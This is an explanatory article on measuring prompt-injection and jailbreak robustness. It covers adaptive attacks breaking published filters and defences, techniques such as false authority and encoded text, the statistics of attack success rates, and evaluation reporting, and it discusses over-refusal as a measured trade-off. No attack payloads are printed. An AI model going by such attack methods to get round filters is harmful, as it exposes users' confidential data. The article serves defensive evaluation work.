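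The gap was wide for the larger version of Meta SecAlign, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained by its developers on simple attacks built from templates. Nasr and colleagues measured an ASR of 5% with AgentDojo's standard static attack and 96% with an automated search.

A static attack can also become too weak to distinguish between systems. AgentDojo's standard attack had an ASR of 0% against GPT-5 mini, both without a defence and with each of seven defences. Under automated search, the ASR for the same eight set-ups ranged from 47% to 81%. The standard attack also does poorly on newer models. In *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), it succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5, while the paper's own adaptive attacker succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios on the Qwen model.

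Organisers can slow this decline by keeping part of a set hidden, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, and by replacing attacks regularly. An old set is still useful for checking model updates. If the assistant's ASR on the same emails rises from 1% to 10% after an update, something has gone wrong.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the best-known comparison of static and adaptive testing in October 2025. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model, four are filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the defences' original evaluations had reported an attack success rate near zero.

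The attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores the results and uses the most promising candidates to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop with four methods: gradient calculations, reinforcement learning (which trains the attacking model on its own successes), automated search and human testers. For each defence they chose the methods they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. Attacks on most of the defences had an ASR above 90%.

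The table shows the results for the four filters on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. "Static" is AgentDojo's standard attack, and "search" is the automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 mini, static | GPT-5 mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
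| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search reached a success rate of at least 90% against three of the filters and 71% against PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed when not under attack, from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially reduced utility, but in their own results Prompt Guard reduced it only slightly, to 72%. The 81% for ProtectAI excludes some of the attacker's tasks that the filter made impossible, so it does not mean that the filter made GPT-5 mini easier to attack.

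The search also received the filter's score and verdict after each attempt, an advantage few senders of hostile email would have.

Human testers did better than the search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since up to about 500 people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result supports using many testers, but it doesn't show that a typical tester is better than a program.

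The 12 defences do not include systems in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside content. Nasr and colleagues left these out because attacks on them would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and reduce utility. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or filters alone, but not against limiting what an agent can do.

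### Can a defence be broken, and how often will it be?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. They say they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. This assumption is standard in computer security, where a defence that fails after a day of computing isn't considered secure.

A company also wants to know how often ordinary attackers will succeed. The hostile sender in its threat model sends ten emails and usually sees no output, and each failed email gives somebody a chance to notice and block the address. An ASR of 90% with 800 queries and full feedback therefore doesn't mean that nine out of ten hostile emails will work. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks. Damianakis and Psounis caution that their results favour the attacker and do not estimate real-world risk.

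Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, and the highest median for any set-up was 110. A sender who can practise on a similar assistant could easily make that many attempts before sending the first email.

Query counts can also show improvements that barely change the final ASR. Retraining Llama 3.3 70B to produce Meta SecAlign 70B reduced the ASR under search only from 100% to 96%, but raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37. An evaluator should therefore report the ASR at several budgets, such as one, ten and 100 attempts, so a company can use the figure closest to its own threat model.

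Later papers mostly accept the criticism of static tests. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers still don't test defences enough against adaptive attackers. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) says that many defences that first looked effective later proved much less robust.

Some developers have since included adaptive attacks in their own evaluations. He et al. trained several models to resist injections and tested them with two automated attackers, a tree search and a genetic search, allowing about 250 attempts per task pair.

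| Model | Defence | ASR, tree search | ASR, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Without an attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8% of user tasks with PIPETTE, compared with 93.8% before the training and 84.5% with SecOPD. The improvement therefore did not come from models losing the ability to complete tasks.

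The attackers in this test were weak, however. Both ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters, and neither had instructions aimed at PIPETTE. Against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the small attackers of He and colleagues reached at most 12.5%, while the search by Nasr and colleagues, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 96% against the larger version. The models and scenarios also differed, so the attacker may explain only part of this gap. Even so, the low rates for PIPETTE would be more convincing if independent testers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model and with human attackers.

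### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had an ASR of 0.2% with one attempt. For 15 independent attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the reported ASR was 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

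The most likely explanation is that the successes were clustered in a few scenarios. Suppose one of the 30 scenarios is vulnerable, with a 6% chance of success per attempt, and the other 29 are completely secure. The average success rate per attempt is 6% / 30, or 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success in the vulnerable scenario is 1 − 0.94¹⁵, or about 60%. The average over all 30 scenarios is then 60% / 30, or 2.0%, which matches the reported figure.

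When successes cluster in a few scenarios, the success rate over several attempts is lower because repeated successes in one scenario count only once. In the most extreme case, every attempt would succeed in 0.2% of scenarios and none elsewhere, so the rate would stay at 0.2% however many attempts the attacker made. An average of 0.2% per attempt is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 3.0% over 15 attempts, so evaluators have to measure the rate over 15 attempts directly.

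The gap was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give about 38% over 15 independent attempts, but the reported figure was 20.0%. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios after 200 attempts each. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have had at least one success.

Clustering does not change the expected number of successful attacks. If 1,000 hostile emails reach the assistant and the average ASR is 0.2%, the company should expect two successes either way.

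Attempts by an adaptive attacker are not independent either, because the attacker learns from each failure. This can make later attempts more likely to succeed, up to a point. In most cases, the search by Nasr and colleagues stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker who is no longer making progress may gain more by starting again with a different approach than by continuing.

### What zero successes allow

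The upper limit of about 2.3% mentioned earlier for Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test comes from its 129 scenarios without a success. Suppose the true share of vulnerable scenarios is *p*. The chance that 129 independent scenarios all hold is (1 − *p*)¹²⁹. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%.

If the true success rate were higher than 2.3%, a run of 129 scenarios without a success would happen less than 5% of the time. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of scenarios.

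| Independent scenarios, no successes | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The testers made ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios, but attempts on the same web page are not independent, because if the first attack fails, the next is likely to fail too. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would therefore give a misleadingly low upper limit of 0.23%. The scenarios may not be fully independent either. If they were all variations on 20 basic situations, the limit could be close to 13.9%.

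The limit applies only to the attacker in the test, in this case professional testers with ten attempts per scenario. Adding scenarios does not extend it to an attacker with 100 attempts or a new technique. The limit also holds only if the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations the system will encounter. A company that wants to show a rate below 1% for its own assistant therefore needs about 300 scenarios drawn from its employees' real work and a test attacker at least as strong as the one it expects.

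### More attacks without more kinds of attack

Developers use successful attacks to train their models as well as to test them. They run an automated attacker against a model, collect the attacks that work and retrain the model to resist them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection produces a more secure model, using two published reinforcement-learning attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

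Each tool attacked the same two small models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained fresh copies of each model on each collection with two methods, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct actions. They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo pairs with one static and two adaptive attacks that were not used in training.

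The table shows the highest ASR of the three attacks, with the number of successes out of 40 in brackets. PIPETTE-Red, in the last column, is the researchers' own attack tool.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
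| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith collected more attacks on both models, but training on them produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons. This is weak evidence that its attacks did harm, because two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, and the third, 19 against 11, gives a p-value of roughly 0.1 if one treats the results as two separate samples. It is safer to conclude that a larger collection brought no reliable benefit.

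He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept reusing a few techniques. Rewarding a tool for each success does little to make it search for a second technique once it has found one that works. Both tools also receive rewards for variety, but these are based on differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it earned the variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

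To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. A second model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. If a tool kept finding relevant new techniques, the score should rise as its collection of successful attacks grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run.

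PIPETTE-Red receives an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that is not yet on its list. Its score reached about 0.60. It also collected the most attacks (8,299), and training on them gave the lowest ASR in all four comparisons. A large collection is therefore not a problem if it is varied.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, and the tools also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled them. He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause. Static attacks had already worked on the original Qwen3-4B in all 40 test pairs, so the percentages apply to known weak spots, not typical tasks.

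Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which developers added automatically generated attacks, most of them based on two templates, to a model's training. The attack success rate (ASR) for an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Counting distinct techniques

If a vendor reports that its agent resisted 10,000 attacks, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends that buyers ask how many different techniques the attacks included, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work. Two emails that impersonate the IT department use the same technique even if they have no sentence in common, while making the same request in encoded text instead counts as a second technique.

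Damianakis and Psounis propose a procedure for counting the attack techniques that succeed. The evaluator chooses a fixed list of techniques before the test. Afterwards, one labelling procedure assigns each successful attack to one or more techniques based only on its text, whatever the attacker intended. Coverage is the share of listed techniques with at least one success, so each successful technique counts once, however many times it worked.

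Coverage depends on how finely the list divides the attacks. The list, PIAtlas, has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. An attacker who succeeds with one sub-technique in each class covers 100% of the classes but less than 5% of the sub-techniques. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same list at the same level.

Larger samples also tend to include more techniques, so Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers at equal numbers of successes. They add a check that doesn't use the list, which removes the attacker's goal from each text and measures how much the remaining texts differ in meaning. This check matters because their tool, AutoPI, has the advantage of writing its attacks from the same list they use to measure coverage. Against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered more than 90% of the techniques, and no other attacker exceeded 65%. But a rival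 tool had a higher ASR at the same cost, so the attacker that succeeds most often isn't necessarily the one that finds the most weaknesses.

A general adaptive attacker can also overlook a technique that works well. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which such an attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to one kind of technique, it succeeded in 64%. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have considerably overestimated the model's safety.

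Coverage of successful attacks does not show what the testers tried without success. An evaluator should therefore report attempts as well. Here is an invented result for the email assistant, with an overall ASR of 3%:

| Technique | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | 800 | 30 |
| False urgency | 150 | 0 |
| Encoded text | 50 | 0 |
| Imitated system messages | 0 | – |

Only one technique worked, but the assistant may still be vulnerable to the other three. If the attempts were independent, the results are consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.0% for false urgency and up to 5.8% for encoded text. Nobody tried imitated system messages, so the company should probably test those next.

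## Reading the three results together

The company now has to decide whether to switch on its email assistant and what to let it do. Its test results are all percentages of different things, so adding or averaging them would be meaningless.

### A worked test report

Suppose the evaluator has tested the model and the filter separately and reports these invented figures.

| Test | What the evaluator ran | Result | 95% interval |
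|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 500 requests, clean and with typos typical of employees | 90% correct when clean, 86% with typos | Drop of 1.5–6.5 points |
| Jailbreak | 40 forbidden behaviours, ten attempts each | 12 of 400 attempts succeeded (3%), in 6 of 40 behaviours (15%) | 7–29% of behaviours |
| Over-refusal | 200 harmless look-alikes | 10 refused (5%) | 2.7–9.0% |
| Injection, filter off | 400 hostile emails, each with a user task | ASR 5%; utility 90% without attack, 82% under attack | ASR 3.3–7.6% |
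| Detector | The same 400 hostile emails and 2,000 harmless ones | Recall 90%, FPR 1% | Recall 87–93%, FPR 0.6–1.5% |

The evaluator can claim that the assistant's accuracy drops by a few points when the input contains typos like those employees make. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't cover paraphrases or deliberate attacks.

The jailbreak result supports the claim that an employee using these techniques can obtain about one in seven of the forbidden behaviours within ten tries. A vendor would probably prefer to quote the 3% figure, which is also correct but measures the success rate of a single attempt.

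The injection test measured the model without its filter, against these 400 emails. Utility fell by eight points although only 5% of the attacks reached their goal, so some of the failed attacks probably still disrupted the user's task. The detector test measured the filter at one threshold and doesn't show how many attacks would succeed.

### Why the two rates can't simply be multiplied

The filter misses 10% of the hostile emails and the model obeys 5%. Multiplying these rates gives the share that would succeed against both (0.5%) only if the model is as likely to obey the emails that the filter misses as the ones it catches.

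Out of 400 emails, the filter missed 40 and the model followed the injected instructions in 20. The combined ASR depends on how many emails are in both groups.

| Relation between the two failures | Emails in both groups | Combined ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys none of the missed emails | 0 | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 2 | 0.5% |
| The failures partly overlap | 12 | 3% |
| The filter misses every email that the model obeys | 20 | 5% |

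The combined rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates, so its maximum here is 5%. Its minimum is zero unless the two rates add up to more than 100%.

The filter and the model could fail on the same attacks either more or less often than chance would predict. A hostile email that reads like a notice from the IT department may get past the filter and also mislead the model. Oddly encoded text may get past the filter, but the model may be unable to decode it, which would reduce the overlap.

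This evaluator used the same 400 emails in both tests and can therefore count the emails that the filter missed and the model obeyed. If there are 12, the model obeyed 30% of the 40 missed emails, and the combined rate is 10% × 30% = 3%. Multiplying the rates works if the second rate comes from attacks that got past the first defence. An evaluator who had tested the filter on one collection and the model on another could not calculate that second rate.

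Even a correct count leaves out how the parts interact. The assistant might open a linked document that the filter never scanned, or an employee might release a message that the filter had held back. OWASP therefore tells testers to use the production versions, permissions and configuration, and to send attacks through the system's normal interface so that they pass through the same filters as in production.

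The evaluator should record which part of the system stopped each attack, because the overall ASR does not show how much the system relies on its filter. If it relies almost entirely on the filter, a small change to the filter could make it much weaker.

A test with no successes would not confirm the 0.5% rate. If that were the true rate, 400 independent attacks would all fail about 13% of the time (0.995⁴⁰⁰), and the 95% upper limit on the success rate after 400 failures is about 0.75%. An attacker who can practise on a similar system will look for emails that defeat both defences, so the share of emails in a fixed test set that defeat both may understate the risk.

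The combined test can also reveal a loss of utility. If a user asks for a summary of ten harmless messages and the filter wrongly holds back 1% of harmless messages at random, the summary will be missing at least one message about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The 90% utility in the report doesn't include this loss, because the evaluator measured utility with the filter off.

### From rates to a decision

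How much a failure rate matters to the company also depends on how often the situation occurs and how much harm a failure does. As in the earlier over-refusal example, suppose employees send 10,000 requests a month, including 500 harmless look-alikes and ten jailbreak attempts. Another 3,000 contain as many typos as the test requests. The mailboxes receive 100,000 emails, ten of them hostile, and the end-to-end test has confirmed the combined ASR of 3%.

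| Event | Calculation | Expected number a month |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong answers because of typos | 3,000 × 4% | 120 |
| Wrongful refusals | 500 × 5% | 25 |
| Forbidden outputs | 10 × 3% | 0.3 |
| Harmless emails held back | 99,990 × 1% | About 1,000 |
| Successful injections | 10 × 3% | 0.3 |

Successful injections happen about once every three months, much less often than emails are wrongly held back, but they matter most if each one sends a confidential attachment to a stranger. With 12 successes in 400 attempts, the interval for the attack success rate runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, or one leak every two to six months. These estimates assume that real attacks are about as effective as the test attacks.

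The company could reasonably switch the assistant on but require an employee to approve any attachment sent outside the company. It might then raise the filter's threshold to reduce false alarms. Both changes alter the system, so the evaluator would have to repeat the end-to-end test and include a check of whether employees notice a suspicious approval request.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly distinguishes automation from augmentation, in which a person stays involved. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone.

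The comment also recommends running each task several times, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If the email assistant always fails on requests about recurring meetings, the company can send those to a person, but it can't do this if the assistant fails on different requests each time. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They describe the findings as preliminary, but it would be unwise to assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

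### What a single score can hide

Many buyers would still like one number. Ganiuly and Smaiyl proposed one for prompt-injection tests in November 2025, the Unified Resilience Score (URS):

URS = α(1 − RDI) + β × SCC + γ × IIM, where α + β + γ = 1.

RDI measures how much task performance falls under attack. SCC is the model's average confidence in its responses, with unsafe responses counted as zero. IIM is the average similarity in meaning between outputs with and without the attack. The Greek letters are weights, which Ganiuly and Smaiyl selected "empirically".

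The choice of weights can decide which system wins. Here are two invented assistants:

| | 1 − RDI | SCC | IIM | URS, equal weights | URS, half the weight on 1 − RDI | URS, half the weight on SCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Assistant B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

If both assistants are always fully confident, A responds unsafely to 40% of the attacks and B to 10%. They still tie with equal weights, and A's vendor could put A ahead by giving task performance more weight.

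The components also lose information. An SCC of 0.80 could come from a model that is always safe but only 80% confident, or from one that is fully confident but unsafe a fifth of the time. IIM compares outputs, so an assistant that secretly forwards a contract and then writes its usual summary would get a nearly perfect score. RDI depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the attacked and clean scores so, taken literally, it becomes infinite if even one answer goes from fully correct to completely wrong.

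The published rankings are best ignored. The URS is a weighted average with non-negative weights, so it can't be lower than its lowest component, yet all four published scores are. For GPT-4, a model from 2023, the components are 0.883, 0.932 and 0.884, but the URS is 0.871. The abstract also reports 9.8% degradation and 96.4% safety for this model, while the results table gives 11.7% and 93.2%.

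A better way of calculating a combined score would still require choosing weights. NIST (2025) is developing its own composite index, CoRIx, and still plans to explore how to weight the indicators and carry measurement uncertainty through to the final result.

### Trade-offs across 121 models

*aiXamine* gives much broader evidence of what an average hides. Its overall score is the plain average of nine group scores, including the jailbreak and input-variation groups described earlier. The table shows six of the 20 highest-ranked models. A higher score is better in every column, so a high over-refusal score means the model refuses few harmless requests.

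| Model | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.2 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 94.4 | 65.1 | 80.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.6 | 85.3 | 69.6 | 80.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.9 | 72.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 48.4 | 76.3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B have the same overall score, although their jailbreak scores differ by 25 points. Gemma scores higher on adversarially altered text, at 75.2 against 61.6. A company worried about employees jailbreaking the model could sensibly choose a different one from a company worried about unusual wording.

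Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests, which Deniz and colleagues call the safety tax. The correlation between the two scores was −0.39, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to −0.20. It accounts for only about 15% of the variance, and GPT-5 mini did well on both measures, so a vendor can't use the trade-off to excuse every level of over-refusal.

Privacy was nearly unrelated to most of the other groups. Its eight correlations with them averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six were not statistically significant. A good jailbreak result is therefore little evidence that a model will protect personal data, which is a serious gap for a program that reads email. The overall score rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to GPT-5 mini, while the privacy score fell by 21.7. The newer model is a "mini" model, so the fall may be related to size as well as to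 the change of generation.

The sharpest contrast came from distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. One model's adversarial robustness score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after developers distilled the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into it. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to a training method that makes the model's decisions brittle. But the tests are classification tasks with few possible answers, so guessing should score far above 2.6. Many of the failures may therefore have been answers in an unusable form, but confirming this would require reading the outputs.

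#### When one score is useful

Deniz and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on weights by reranking the top 15 models for six kinds of user, such as a healthcare provider or a company that needs a coding assistant. Switching from one user's priorities to another's reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average, and one model's position varied by 13 places. Rankings from 10,000 random sets of weights agreed fairly well with the equal-weight ranking (a Kendall's τ of 0.775, equivalent to reversing about 11% of pairs), and the broad tiers stayed stable.

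This is a good argument for using a single score to screen candidates. A company can't practically run 400 hostile emails against each of 121 models, but it can use a composite score to eliminate those that do badly on most tests. It can't use that score to choose reliably among the best, since only 8.4 points separate first place from twentieth. Once the list is down to five or six, and before seeing the results, the company should set a minimum for each result that matters, so that strength in one area can't make up for an unacceptable weakness in another. It also has to add its own test of hostile email, which *aiXamine* lacks.

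NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, likewise starts from the organisation's own objectives. Its four-stage method produces a customised assessment of several tests.

### A reporting checklist

A reader can check the evaluator's claims only if the report records how each number was produced. The most detailed official advice on this is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU. It covers automated evaluations, mostly of capability, and leaves out red-team tests, agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results. Most of the email assistant's security tests therefore fall outside its formal scope, though much of its advice still applies.

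| Item | Example entry for the email assistant | What *Best Practice* recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Model version, provider, reasoning effort, operator's instructions, permissions, filter on or off | Record the version, provider and settings, and whether safeguards are on |
| Threat model | Outside sender who controls one email and sees no output | Mentions threat models only as an aid to choosing a benchmark |
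| Attack source | 400 emails: 250 from a public set, 150 written for this test | Document any jailbreak methods and their effects |
| Attempts | One per email; ten per forbidden behaviour | Document the number of trials and how the score combines them |
| Judge | Mail log for injections; a model for jailbreaks, with both error rates | Validate a model judge against people on a representative sample |
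| Threshold | 0.70, chosen on separate validation data | Record scoring settings; no specific advice on detectors |
| Utility | 90% without attack, 82% under attack, filter off | No specific item |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals, with the number of independent scenarios | Report standard errors or intervals |
| Untested families | Images, audio, multi-turn jailbreaks, data poisoning | State the scope and acknowledge what it excludes |

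The evaluator should fill in every row, even if only with "not tested", because a blank could mean either that nobody ran the test or that somebody left out a poor result. The case studies in *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed standard format for evaluation reports, mark information that developers have not made public.

For the last row, OWASP recommends stating which parts of an agentic system the testers covered, how deeply, and with how many attacks. It also recommends reporting how often attacks worked instead of a single pass or fail result.

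US guidance is voluntary and still in draft. NIST introduced the draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton's comment, the draft recommends quantifying uncertainty, considering results for individual test items alongside averages, and qualifying claims. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. For the email assistant, results for each hostile email would let a reader calculate how often the filter and the model fail on the same email.

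The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published advice that is closer to the jailbreak test. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers developers five principles and a reporting template. AISI recommends combining all the evidence with a plan for regular reassessment to justify the claim that the safeguards meet their requirements and will continue to do so. It also sees value in letting third parties criticise this justification. The company could adopt the idea of regular reassessment by adding a date for the next test to its checklist.

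The EU has the firmest wording. According to the international network's document, the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets three requirements for model evaluations. A result must not come from a flaw in the test (internal validity), must carry over to real conditions (external validity), and must be repeatable by other people (reproducibility). An account of the judge's errors helps with internal validity, a realistic threat model with external validity, and a record of versions and settings with reproducibility. The code is addressed to developers of general-purpose models, so a company that builds an email assistant on such a model would normally follow the checklist by choice or ask for it in its vendor contract.
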